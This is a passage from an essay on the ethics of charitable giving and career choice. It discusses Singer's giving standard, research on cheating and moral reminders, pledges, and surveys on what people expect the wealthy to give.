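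Constantly thinking about what one owes is a further burden. *What (If Anything) is Wrong with High-Frequency Trading?* retells Singer's story of Julia, an effective altruist who found shopping maddening because she couldn't buy ice cream without asking whether she needed it as much as a poor woman needed to get her child vaccinated. She and her husband decided to give away half their income and treat the rest as their own, and she went back to buying ice cream. They gave far more than a tenth, but with a fixed budget she no longer had to argue with herself in every shop.

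### Whether asking for more gets more

Singer asks the public to give much less than he thinks they owe, because he expects a modest standard to raise more money. Berg reports that the philosopher Ben Sachs questions this kind of caution, finding little evidence that demanding a lot from people puts them off. Sachs suggests that most people live up to their commitments most of the time and fall only a little short when they don't, so a higher standard should produce more help.

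Suppose a charity asks 100 graduates for 10 per cent of their income, and 50 agree but give only 9 per cent. That raises the equivalent of 4.5 salaries. If the charity asked for 30 per cent and those who agreed gave 27, it would raise slightly more from just 17 donors. The larger request could therefore put off about two thirds of the donors without reducing the total. But it would raise less over time if the people who agreed to 30 per cent soon stopped giving.

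Sachs's main evidence for small shortfalls comes from cheating experiments that Nina Mazar and colleagues published in 2008. The researchers paid people for each test problem they solved and gave some of them a chance to exaggerate their scores. Those who had the chance consistently cheated, but only by a little. In Mazar's view, people want the money but also want to keep thinking of themselves as honest.

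One of these experiments also tested a kind of moral pressure. Before the test, some participants tried to recall the Ten Commandments and others tried to recall ten books they had read at school. Among those who could cheat, the Commandments group claimed to have solved 1.45 fewer problems on average than the books group. In 2018, Bruno Verschuere and colleagues published the combined results of 25 attempts to repeat the experiment. In the main analysis, of 19 attempts, the Commandments group claimed 0.11 more problems, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This removes a reason to think that reminding people of a moral standard makes them behave better, though it doesn't refute the claim that people cheat only a little. The finding about reminders is more relevant to someone urging Mara to leave the orchestra.

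Berg doubts that the experiments tell us much about lifelong commitments. If people will cheat for ten cents in a single session, they may reject a standard that costs them thousands of dollars a year, or fall much further short of it. Sachs admits that this is possible.

A duty to change careers is also harder to nearly fulfil than a pledge to donate. Somebody who promises 10 per cent and gives nine has done nearly everything she promised. Mara has to either leave the orchestra or stay, and if she left for four years instead of forty, she would have done a tenth of what the duty required.

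By 2023, more than 8,000 people had signed Giving What We Can's pledge to donate at least a tenth of their income. Signing doesn't guarantee that they will donate, and people who sign are unusually willing to give. Even if they all kept the pledge for life, that would show little about people who agreed to give only because their friends made them feel guilty. Aloyo suggests that someone who sees giving as an onerous obligation may feel worse, at least for a while, than someone who never had the money. Moral pressure could therefore make giving feel worse for the people it persuades.

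### Who people think should help

People expect more of the rich. In *High-status individuals are held to higher ethical standards* (2023), Trautmann, Wang and colleagues asked 2,243 Americans how much of $100 one person should give to another, varying the two people's incomes. When both earned $40,000, the average answer was about $50. It was $36 when the giver earned less than $40,000 and $66 when the giver earned more. In a separate survey, respondents judged offences such as tax fraud and keeping a mistaken bank transfer more harshly when a rich person committed them. Respondents with low incomes accounted for most of the difference.

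These experiments varied people's income but not their talent, and the harsher judgments were about wrongdoing rather than failing to help. So they don't show that anyone would condemn a gifted mathematician for playing the cello instead of doing high-impact work.

People's opinions about who is rich enough to give also depend on their own income. In *Passing the Buck to the Wealthier*, Berman, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2020) asked 1,022 people what percentage of income others should donate. For every $10,000 less they earned, respondents said someone earning $100,000 should give about 1.2 percentage points more. Higher earners reported having less money to spare than poorer respondents expected, set themselves a lower standard, and thought people richer than themselves should give more. Fortune (2023) reports a survey with a similar pattern, in which 59 per cent of households with incomes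 above $70,000 said wealthier people should drive donations, compared with 47 per cent of all households.

Setting savings aside for a particular purpose can change how much people think the owner should donate. Berman and colleagues described a couple who earned $50,000 and saved $12,000 of it. When $10,000 of the savings was for retirement, respondents thought the couple should donate $866 a year on average. When only $2,000 was for retirement and the rest had no set purpose, the average rose to $1,171, although the couple's income, spending and total savings were the same.

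These findings show what people believe about the duties of the rich, and people can be wrong. Someone who bases those duties on ability has particular reason not to rely on popular opinion. *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment* (Buckwalter and Turri, 2015) found in eight experiments that people attribute moral obligations even to those who are unable to fulfil them. By that standard, Mara could have a duty to do work that she was completely unable to do.

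The studies may still help her predict her own behaviour. To an orchestra musician, a trader's salary looks like more than anyone could need. If she takes the trading job, she will probably find she has less to spare than she expected, and start to think the firm's partners should be the ones to give.
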